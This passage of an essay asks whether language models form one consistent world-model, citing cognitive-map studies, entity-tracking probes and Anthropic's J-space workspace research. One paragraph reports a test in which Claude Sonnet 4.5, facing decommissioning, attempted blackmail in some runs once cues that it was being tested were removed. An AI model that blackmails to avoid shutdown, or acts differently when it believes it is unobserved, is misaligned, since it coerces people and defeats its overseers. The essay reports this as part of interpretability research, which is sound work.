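Lewis's mistake about Princeton was not unusual. Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, reviewed evidence that people's memories of places are systematically distorted, partly because people group places into regions and relate them to reference points. Some of the remembered layouts are geometrically impossible. *Spatial memory distortions for the shapes of walked paths* cites studies in which people's memories of familiar places broke the rule that going through a third place can't be shorter than going directly. A person would break it by remembering the library as 300 metres from the station, the station as 200 metres from the school, and the library as 600 metres from the school.

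In *Cognitive Maps, Cognitive Collages, and Spatial Mental Models*, Tversky suggests that people's mental representations of many places are less like maps than collages. She adds that people seem to represent simple or well-known places coherently, though only in rough outline. They can use the outline to draw inferences and to imagine the place from another viewpoint, but perhaps not to judge distances accurately.

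Virtual reality allows a stricter test because researchers can build physically impossible places. *Metric information in cognitive maps* describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues (2017), who put people in a virtual hedge maze with two invisible "wormholes". Walking into one instantly moved a person to another part of the maze and turned them through 90 degrees, with no visible break. Only one of the 50 participants reported noticing anything odd about the space. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) found that people in similar mazes could usually take the shortest route to an object they had seen before, even though people in an earlier study had made gross errors when pointing to objects in such mazes. People in the impossible mazes chose turns partly by whether those turns had led them to a target before. Like the networks trained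 on taxi routes through Manhattan, they could find their way without a consistent map.

Researchers disagree about what people store instead. For spatial memory on a sphere, *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment* proposes that people have several flat local maps that they combine flexibly. *Metric information in cognitive maps* considers whether people instead distort an impossible maze to fit it into one ordinary map. On either account, what people remember can fail to match the place they walked through, or any possible place, even though each view along the way looks normal. The 49 people who noticed nothing presumably saw ordinary hedge wherever they looked.

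### What this means for the constraint

Inconsistent answers on different occasions are not enough to show that a system fails the globality constraint. If they were, Lewis would have failed it, along with nearly everyone else. But Metzinger based the constraint on human experience, and probably nothing meets it if healthy, awake people don't.

Metzinger's constraint applies only to active content. On the train, all of Lewis's conscious contents could have belonged to a model in which both the street and the railway ran north–south. That model would have been wrong about Princeton, but it could still have met the constraint, as a dream can.

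This argument removes one reason to doubt that language models have a single world-model, but gives no reason to think they do. A program that followed unconnected rules of thumb would also contradict itself from one conversation to the next, and it would have no world-model at any moment.

People can also give different answers for reasons that have little to do with fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the guesses drew on different fragments, with different errors. But averaging would also help if both guesses came from one store of information with random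 noise added, because the noise would partly cancel out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about why people's answers vary.

### When both beliefs come to mind

An obvious objection to comparing people with language models is that people usually fix a contradiction once they notice it. Lewis, for example, changed his mind as soon as he put his beliefs together. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, a belief and its negation trigger revision if they are in the same fragment, but need not if they are in different fragments.

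People can take a while to repair a contradiction, though, even when they have most of the relevant information in mind. Egan tells of a friend who was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power went out. The friend went upstairs to check email instead, on a computer that needed the same electricity, and saw the mistake at once when it didn't turn on. The friend had known all along that computers need electricity, but had not used that knowledge when making the plan.

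The friend knew the power was out but still planned to use the computer. This was a failure to integrate information within a few minutes, not a contradiction between one week and the next. If people can do this and still have one conscious world, a similar lapse should not rule out a single world-model in a language model. For example, a model might recognise that a bridge is closed and still expect the café beside it to be full of commuters. It would be stronger evidence against a single world-model if the model kept expecting them after someone pointed out that they all come over the bridge.

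Sometimes people keep using information even though they remember that it was corrected. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, in which people read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next said that there were none. After ten minutes of another task, they answered questions about the fire. Ninety percent of those who had read the correction still referred to the paint or gas, for example by blaming the toxic fumes on burning paint. Yet more than 90 percent could recall the correction when asked.

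Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original story and the correction, and that the question determined which belief they used. But some participants may have offered the original explanation without believing it, because the messages gave them no other. In any case, Johnson and Seifert asked about the correction and the causes of the fire in separate questions, so the results don't show that anyone had both claims clearly in mind and left the conflict unresolved.

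Merging fragments also isn't always an improvement. Egan argues that people who tend to form some beliefs unreliably may do better to keep those beliefs separate, so that they don't distort their other beliefs. He also points out that people can resolve a contradiction badly, for instance by keeping the belief with worse evidence.

The objection is correct that repair matters, but we still can't infer a failure of globality from inconsistent answers. The objection shows that people and language models could differ in what they do when conflicting contents are active together, and answers given on separate occasions can't reveal that difference. They may also differ in how long a repair lasts, but that matters only for the persistent reading of the constraint.

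### Two contents guiding one person at once

Some contradictions in people's beliefs are harder to explain away because both sides affect behaviour at the same time. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a student plays expert chess while sincerely giving other players terrible advice. Elga and Rayo point out that a cyclist usually begins a right turn by steering left, but most cyclists would tell a learner to steer right.

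Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, cites experiments in which a visual illusion changes what people say but not how they reach. People report that one of two same-sized objects looks smaller, yet they open their fingers equally wide to pick up either one. Brain damage can produce a more dramatic split. Elga and Rayo describe a patient, D.F., who could not say which way a slot was tilted or turn a card to match it. When asked to put the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached.

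A defender of the constraint can reply that only one of the conflicting contents is conscious. That is plausible for D.F., who seemed completely unaware of the visual cues that guided her hand, and for the cyclist's steering. Metzinger expects people to have many active contents outside their conscious model. But the reply would be circular if the only reason for calling a content unconscious were that it didn't fit the model. Researchers can partly avoid this problem with people by asking them what they see. That method is much weaker with a language model, as Claude's mistaken account of its own addition shows. Researchers would need another way to identify the contents that belong together, such as finding which ones many of the language model's processes can use.

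A more radical possibility is that people's consciousness is less unified than Metzinger thinks. Schwitzgebel contrasts two versions of global workspace theory. According to the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a content either enters a single workspace and becomes available to all the processes connected to it, or stays out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame. On his view there is no single workspace, and a content can influence some processes without being available to others, much as a singer can be famous in one country and unknown in another. The grip experiments seem to favour Dennett, since information about the object's true size affects how people grip it but not what they say about its size.

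Defenders of Dehaene's view can treat such cases as exceptions, or they can argue that the information reaches the hand unconsciously or that people's reports of their experience are incomplete. Schwitzgebel considers the question unsettled, though he notes that most supporters of the theory believe in a single workspace.

If Dennett is right, people may not fully meet the globality constraint either, so their contradictions would no longer show that a system can be inconsistent and still meet it. But failing the constraint would not by itself distinguish a language model from people. We would have to compare how well each integrates its active contents, and that comparison is still useful if integration comes in degrees, as Wiese's account of wholeness allows.

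A fair test would therefore present the conflicting claims together to both the person and the language model. Suppose both read a description of a town that says its main street and railway run in different directions, and later says that the two are parallel. Asked to draw a map, a careful reader would find that the lines don't fit and either drop one of the claims or object to the description. A language model with one integrated model of the town should do the same. If it instead used the stated directions to answer a question about north and the parallel layout to answer one about walking to the station, without registering the conflict, it would be relying on inconsistent claims with all three in view. Lewis did this only when he kept the claims apart.

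## Does a model build one consistent picture of a situation within a text?

To notice that a street and a railway described in a text don't fit together, a model must represent the layout of the town as well as the sentences about it. Tehenan and colleagues could use probes to find where a cup was in a described room, but nothing in those rooms moved. Most texts are harder because each sentence can change the situation without stating every consequence.

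*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested whether two early models, BART and T5, track changes to a situation described in a text. Each text listed the contents of several beakers, such as two units of green liquid in the first, and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. After an instruction to pour the first beaker into the second, the first is empty, though no sentence states this. Li and colleagues trained the models to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe to read each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that had introduced that beaker.

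The probe was right for 75 percent of the beakers, compared with 63 percent for assuming that no beaker had changed. It got every beaker right in only 8 percent of texts for BART and 14 percent for T5. In a text adventure with keys, doors and chests, it recovered the complete situation about half the time.

Li and colleagues got a more impressive result by intervening on the model's activations. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second drained. They ran a model on the first text, but replaced its activations at the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. Neither text left both beakers empty, but 75 percent of the instructions T5 then wrote were consistent with both being empty, compared with 38 percent without the replacement. So the models had at least a local world-model that affected what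 they wrote.

BART and T5 read the whole text with an encoder, in which each word can draw on the words after it, so the vector at the first mention of a beaker can encode the beaker's final state. In most current models, including those behind today's chatbots, a later instruction can't change the vector at an earlier mention, so the model has to represent the new state somewhere else or work it out when it needs it.

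### Keeping a record or working it out when asked

Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and someone swaps the contents of R and S. A reader could update her picture of the boxes immediately, or she could remember the original contents and the swap, and combine them only when someone asks about Box R.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested four Gemma and Llama models with between 3 and 12 billion weights. The models mostly computed the effect of a swap when answering, instead of updating their whole picture when they read about it. Oh and Demberg copied activations between runs with different arrangements of the boxes. If a model had updated its whole picture after the swap, copying the activations at the end of that sentence should have changed its answers about every box. It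 mainly affected the answer about one box, while copying the activations just before the answer had a stronger effect on all three. At that point, the model seems to redirect retrieval to the description of Box S and then get "sock" from the original sentence. These experiments involved only very simple swaps.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found much the same with seven boxes and longer series of changes. They used an existing test, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) explains its design. Results have to be separated by how many operations affect the box in question, because a model can answer about an untouched box by copying its original description.

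In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on computer code, probes at the last word before the answer detected whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. Other probes located each mentioned object among all seven boxes with less than 30 percent accuracy, compared with about 12 percent by chance. Tang and colleagues also found no sign of a running record at the end of each operation, or that the model worked through the changes one by one in successive layers.

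Whether this counts against a single world-model depends on whether such a model must integrate information before it is needed. Metzinger describes a model that integrates its contents constantly, but in these experiments the language model seems to do so only when asked a question. It is like a shopkeeper who never updates her stock list but goes through all her deliveries and sales whenever a customer asks for something. Her answers could be perfectly consistent, though she would never have the whole stock in mind. On a strict reading, the language model has the information for one picture of the boxes but doesn't assemble it. People may not meet this standard either, since psychologists have long debated how much readers infer before they need to.

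A more serious problem is that the model can use a faulty method to work out the answer. When a text says to remove a jar from Box 2, CodeLlama marks the jar as removed, largely regardless of the box. That works as long as there is only one jar. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail if Boxes 0 and 3 each contained a pill and someone removed the one in Box 0. Asked about Box 3, CodeLlama left out the remaining pill 56 percent of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 27 percent of the time. Erasing the mark restored the pill to the answer in about three-quarters of these cases.

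This is a failure to integrate information within a single text, because a change to one box spreads to a box it shouldn't affect. Larger models don't necessarily have this problem. When someone removed a peach from one box and later put it in another, CodeLlama lost track of the peach in 62 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

Models can also track a situation by writing down its current state. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) found in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing states, especially when they reasoned step by step, whereas older models often failed after a certain number of steps. Once a model has written "Box R now contains the sock", it can look up the new state directly. A model that reasons before answering may therefore have an up-to-date picture in its text without ever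 forming one in its activations.

### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

The box task tests whether a model follows changes that make sense. Psychologists who study reading have written stories in which an event conflicts with something earlier in the text. In one, Mary is a strict vegetarian but later orders a cheeseburger. A matching version doesn't mention her diet, so the order is unremarkable. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) gave 25 pairs of stories like these to six models with between 7 and 72 billion weights.

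Linear probes could distinguish the incoherent stories from the coherent ones with 80 to 96 percent accuracy at the end of the sentence containing the conflict. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to between 60 and 82 percent. When the models rated coherence on a scale from 1 to 7, they often gave coherent and incoherent stories nearly the same rating.

| Model | Probe at the conflict | Probe at the end | Rating of coherent stories | Rating of incoherent stories |
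|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasons first) | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Reasoning wasn't a reliable remedy. Qwen3-8B sometimes objected to innocent details, such as a man doing extra workouts before and after his walks.

The gap between probes and ratings matters because integration requires more than a trace of the conflict somewhere in the activations. If Qwen2.5-7B's activations encode the contradiction between Mary's order and her diet, but this doesn't affect the model's later output about the story, the information isn't globally available.

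But de Langis and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected surprise rather than contradiction, since a cheeseburger is an unlikely order for a vegetarian and a model that predicts words has to represent how unlikely it is. The drop by the end of the story is also ambiguous, because the information could remain at the earlier position, where attention can still reach it. And a rating depends on how much one lapse should count against an otherwise sensible story. Asking the model what to cook for Mary next week would be more revealing. A model with an integrated picture should mention that the story gives conflicting evidence about her diet, or suggest that she has stopped being a vegetarian.

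The probes were better at detecting events that didn't fit their setting, such as a man dressing in faded jeans for a formal restaurant, than at detecting characters who acted against an established trait. General knowledge about restaurants is enough to make the jeans look odd, but only the story establishes that Mary is a vegetarian. If the difference is real, these models do worse when spotting an inconsistency depends more on connecting one part of a text with another.

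The evidence for a difference is weak, though, with only 10 stories of the first kind and 15 of the second. De Langis and colleagues also report that setting conflicts caused a larger increase in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to a model. But the sentences used to test setting conflicts had higher perplexity even in the coherent stories. In the 18 original pairs, average perplexity rose by similar factors, 1.5 to 2.2 for trait conflicts and 1.5 to 2.1 for setting conflicts.

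### A grid of unrelated words

When a story mentions a restaurant, a model can draw on thousands of other texts about restaurants. To test whether a model can build a structure from the prompt alone, Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a list by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour, then gave Llama-3.1-8B the list without the grid. Once the list was long enough, the model's average activations for the 16 words formed a recognisable grid, and the model usually predicted a neighbour of the current word as the next one.

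They also arranged the days of the week in a scrambled circle. The usual order remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the scrambled order appeared in the next two. With enough text, the model still followed the scrambled order. Both orders were active at once, and the prompt determined which one the model used for its predictions.

But the model might not need a grid to make these predictions. According to *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, it can predict "bird" after "apple" by copying what followed "apple" earlier in the text. Switching off the attention heads that do this copying substantially reduced the model's accuracy. The grid in the activations could then be a by-product of copying.

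Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that the model both copies word pairs it has seen and infers the structure behind them. They gave it a mix of walks on a grid and walks on a ring, both built from the same 16 words, and recovered the two shapes from different directions in its activations. They also inserted late activations from a run on one shape into a run on the other. The model's preference for the first shape's neighbours carried over, even for pairs missing from the second prompt. This doesn't settle whether the model inferred the structure, because the first prompt probably contained those pairs and the model could have copied them.

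Their better evidence is that adding a single "grid minus ring" direction moved the model's predictions about 45 percent of the way from ring to grid, while random directions had almost no effect. Adding the direction worked much less well for individual pairs the model hadn't seen. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also concludes from walks on a larger grid that copying is not the whole explanation.

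A model that has inferred a grid should be able to use it in another task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed each walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and then asked for the partner of a new word. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights reached only about 40 percent accuracy even on the small grids, where they did best. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so those models could learn the rule but could not apply it to the grid in their own activations.

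GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini answered almost perfectly when it had the coordinates, and it could usually recognise that a walk came from a grid of the right size. Both models date from 2025, and better ones have since replaced them. The task is also hard for people, few of whom could reconstruct a grid from 1,500 words without drawing it. Still, Lepori and colleagues found that the open models had an orderly representation that served one task and was largely unavailable to others. Metzinger's constraint rules this out for conscious contents.

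### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

The scrambled weekdays contradict what a model has learned, but neither order is false. A prompt can also state a falsehood, such as the wrong director for a film. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one such sentence before a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave the false answer 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 gave it 98 percent.

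Without the false sentence, Claude had answered only 52 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 only 62 percent, so they often had no correct answer to override. But in another version, the prompt reminded each model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence, and Claude still adopted the falsehood on 93 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and GPT-5.5 on 98 percent.

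Both models accepted the falsehood less often when their own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation, but they still did so about 85 percent of the time, and a little over 70 percent of the time for the best-known subjects. Instructing models to use their own knowledge had a much larger effect. Given that instruction and the same kind of false sentence, GPT-5.5 repeated the falsehood only 6 percent of the time and Claude 8 percent, though DeepSeek V3 still did so 71 percent of the time.

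So accepting a falsehood from the prompt doesn't erase the stored answer, at least in GPT-5.5 and Claude. They may have a single world-model that represents both what is true and what the document claims, just as a person can read a novel set in a fictional London without forgetting the real one. Or they might hold two unconnected answers, with an instruction determining which one they give. Jeripity Venkata scored the responses by searching for names, so the scores don't show whether a model detected the conflict.

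Models don't seem to have separate, fixed pathways for the prompt and for stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads that favour one source or the other. In that research, slight changes to the degree of conflict between the two made heads switch roles. A better way to test integration would be to ask the model about consequences, such as which director's career the film belongs to.

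### Longer texts

Almost all of this evidence comes from short texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read only a sentence or two before each question about a false claim, and the walks given to GPT-5 were about 1,500 words long.

More text can help when it keeps repeating the same structure, as a random walk does, but the benefit may not last. In one of Lepori and colleagues' examples, OLMo-2-13B quickly formed a representation of 16 words arranged in a line, but the representation broke down later in the same prompt.

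A novel is harder because the situation keeps changing. In CodeLlama, the record of which object was in which box became harder to read as operations accumulated, while a simpler signal that an object had been removed, regardless of the box, stayed fairly stable. If larger models have the same weakness, they should make more mistakes about who has what as a story gets longer, even if they remember each event. Researchers could test this with a novel in which a character lends her car to her brother in chapter two and takes it back in chapter thirty. They could then ask the model who can drive to the station, whose insurance matters and what is parked outside the brother's house.

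## Does a shared internal workspace join the parts into one world-model?

A language model reading about a woman who lends her car to her brother might use different mechanisms to reason about travel, insurance and parking. It could still give consistent answers if those mechanisms all used the same representation of the loan.

Global workspace theory, proposed by Bernard Baars and developed by Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, says that human brains share information in roughly this way. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside consciousness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all of these processes can read. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, so contents compete to enter it.

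*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) reported a common observation that standard language models don't seem to have a global workspace. The residual stream connects all the layers, but it isn't a workspace because it carries everything the model passes between them, down to the part of speech of the current word, while a workspace holds only a small selection. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that training produces such a selection anyway, which they call J-space. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

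### How Anthropic found J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model readier to say particular words, whether or not it goes on to say them. Nudging the vector at one position in a middle layer can change the score of every word in the vocabulary, at that position and all later ones. In a single text, a nudge might favour "orange" only because of a quirk of that text, so they averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. A nudge that raises the score of "orange" by two points in one text and does nothing in the other 999 has an average effect of 0.002, while one that raises it by half a point in every text has an average effect of 0.5.

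Let *h* be the vector in the middle layer and *z* the vector in the last layer. The researchers calculate *J* = E[∂*z*/∂*h*], a matrix that estimates how *z* changes, on average, when *h* changes slightly. The model already has a matrix, *W*, that turns *z* into a score for every word. Apart from a rescaling step, *WJh* scores each word by how strongly *h* inclines the model to say it, now or later. Mathematicians call a matrix like *J* a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

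The J-lens gives each token its own direction in the activations. J-space consists of the patterns that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It isn't a separate part of the network, and it accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Its content is meaningful only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

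In one demonstration, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. As the model wrote "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" highest in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven".

### One edit, several answers

To test whether the model uses the information in J-space or only records it there, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured the activations' components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

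They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new step in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This is expected if the model identifies the animal first and then looks up its number of legs. If the direction for "spider" instead already contained some "8", so that swapping the animals also swapped the answers, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

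The researchers also tested whether the rest of the activations could do the job equally well. For 90 prompts, they built a representation of the intermediate step without using the J-lens, then split it into the part inside J-space and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials, although that part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they prevented the new concept from getting back into J-space in later layers.

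A workspace should also make the same content available to many processes. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. The full test covered sixteen functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength.

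These totals count each answer separately, so they don't show how often one swap changed all four answers about the same country. If every function had the same independent chance of success, all four answers would change together only about 2.5 percent of the time at normal strength (0.396⁴) and 8 percent at double strength (0.526⁴). The real figure is probably higher, especially for countries, which gave the most reliable results, because swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space, and a weak concept would tend to affect all four answers at once. Swaps of number words worked least well, perhaps because the model does arithmetic with small numbers outside J-space or represents them along directions that don't match the words for them.

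The model's weights also seem to favour J-space. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplified J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copied them from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1 percent of these heads, Sonnet 4.5's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54 to 9 percent, but its next-word prediction changed at only 5 percent of positions.

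J-space can also hold a judgement about a whole situation. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to decommission the model that day. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional". In 71 percent of runs, the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it called the scenario a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13. The model's judgement about whether the emails were real or staged therefore affected what it said and, occasionally, what it did. This result comes closer than anything in the spider experiment to showing the model placing contents in one world.

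### What carries on regardless

Other processes are unaffected by changes to J-space. The clearest case involves eight short passages, each in a language the text never names. After a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space at the words of the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
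| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence in J-space doesn't prove that the model is using it for the current task.

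Line-breaking gave a similar result. The model can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each new line at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters the lines contain. No numbers appeared in J-space while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked for the character count or its first letter. In one passage, the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in J-space. The model's reported count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but it still broke the line in the same place.

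The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, this reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding an answer in a passage. Its performance on translation, analogies and sonnet-writing fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

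Anthropic published outside researchers' invited responses to the work as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In theirs, Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache describe a preliminary experiment on how a model connects separate parts of a text. The model read sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" ended with "river". Removing J-space contents made the model worse at supplying the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

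### Unconscious routine or a second picture of the passage?

After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 named the passage's language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. Dehaene and Naccache think results like this match the division between conscious and unconscious processing in people. A fluent Spanish speaker can finish a Spanish sentence without thinking about which language it is in, and a person's hand can adjust to an object's true size even while the person reports an illusory one. Since Metzinger's constraint covers only conscious contents, routine processes that don't use J-space would not violate it.

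That defence needs an independent way to tell which processes are routine. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not depend on J-space. This definition may be useful, but it would make it true by definition that J-space unifies everything except automatic processing, so the results could no longer count as evidence for that claim.

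The question about switching languages is the most awkward case, because the model answers it in words, and being able to report something is the usual sign that a person is conscious of it. But the model can answer without using the name of either language, because it only has to detect that one sentence differs from those around it. Continuing the passage doesn't require the name either, since the preceding words are enough to make Spanish words likely.

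The researchers made the swap only at the words of the question, so the activations for the passage still contained everything that marked it as Spanish, and attention could still read them. The edit created the conflict. Normally, the label "Spanish" and the habits that produce Spanish sentences both depend on the same passage and agree.

The result is still evidence against close integration. In an integrated model of the passage, a new label should change whatever depends on the passage's language, or the evidence in the passage should correct the label. Neither happened, but the language model may have had little chance to correct the label. In the line-breaking experiment, for example, the researchers held the altered numbers in place at every position.

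A second world-model isn't needed to explain any of this. There was one J-space, and some processes didn't use it. The processes that produce Spanish sentences could work from the preceding words without representing the passage as Spanish, so they would not represent its language in a conflicting way. Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably divided model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. That would be much better evidence of two models of one passage.

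After making the swap, the experimenters could ask the model to name the language of the inserted sentence, name the language of the rest, and say whether the two differ, all in a single answer. If it replied "French", "French" and "yes", it would have used incompatible contents together without reconciling them. If it objected that the passage looked Spanish after all, it would have used the passage to correct the label. Gurnee and colleagues asked their questions separately, so their results don't show which would happen.

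### A set, a stream or a workspace

In another of the invited responses, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims that can be confused when people use the word "workspace". The weakest is that a model has a *privileged set* of representations, which it can report, control and reason with more flexibly than others. A stronger claim is that it has a *privileged stream*, a set of this kind whose members also belong together, for example because the same mechanisms control how they enter and what they affect. The strongest is that it has a full *global workspace*, a stream that connects specialised modules, has limited capacity, sends its contents to every module, and uses its current contents to help select what enters next.

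They consider the evidence for a privileged set of representations strong and don't object to the term "global workspace", but they aren't convinced that these representations form a stream. Some may be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence between the two kinds. The J-lens selects activations by their effect on later words, so it should pick out both kinds even if they affect those words in different ways.

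Butlin and his co-authors give some weight to the attention heads that copy J-space contents, since these look like a shared mechanism. But the evidence for the heads is average scores over many directions, and a head could get a high average by copying only some fragments of J-space or by copying its contents inaccurately. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what causes a representation to enter J-space. Until that is known, nobody can say whether current contents influence what comes next in the way a stream requires. Butlin and his co-authors think it somewhat likely that further work will find a deeper explanation of what J-space representations have in common.

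J-space may not be the only privileged structure in a model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes another, defined by its relation to the model's final prediction, and says transformers probably have several. The paper leaves open whether this structure overlaps with J-space.

For Metzinger's purposes, the difference between a set and a stream matters more than the difference between a stream and a full workspace. A set of accessible representations could meet his availability requirement even if they weren't connected to one another. In a stream, what the model already represents would influence what it represents next. Butlin and his co-authors say this could allow the model to form "a coherent, evolving representation of the current situation", which is much closer to a world-model. It matters less whether the rest of the network consists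 of neat modules, because Metzinger's constraint doesn't require them.

### How much fits in

Limited capacity is one sign of a stream, because contents that compete for the same space must at least affect one another. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once. Dehaene and Naccache at first found this high compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, but they suspected that many of the 25 were redundant, since several words can describe one object or scene.

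Gurnee and colleagues then had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, J-space at any comma held only about six of the words already read across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly the whole category appeared in J-space after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared from J-space after a single colour. Dehaene and Naccache take this to mean that J-space holds many words but only a few coherent ideas.

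"Coherent" has a weaker meaning here than in Metzinger's constraint. After the model read only the word "shark", its J-space contained "whale", "swimming", "ocean" and "submarine". These words are related, but they don't describe a situation. We can't tell from them whether the shark is following the submarine, or even whether there is a submarine.

Another experiment comes closer to Metzinger's idea that a single world-model settles ambiguities such as the Necker cube. Dehaene and Naccache's version of workspace theory makes a related prediction. It predicts "ignition", in which a content enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names and put the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. Around the layer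 where J-space begins to have content, they shifted sharply towards one country or the other, even when the proportions were nearly equal.

So the model usually commits to one reading of an ambiguous word. It would be stronger evidence of one world-model if it did the same for a whole text, for instance by settling on one layout when two sentences describe a town differently. The blended vectors involved only one word in one sentence, so they don't show whether J-space settles such conflicts.

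### Who did what to whom

A world-model has to represent relations as well as things. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words but describe different events. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their method treats J-space as a bag of concepts. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts are related.

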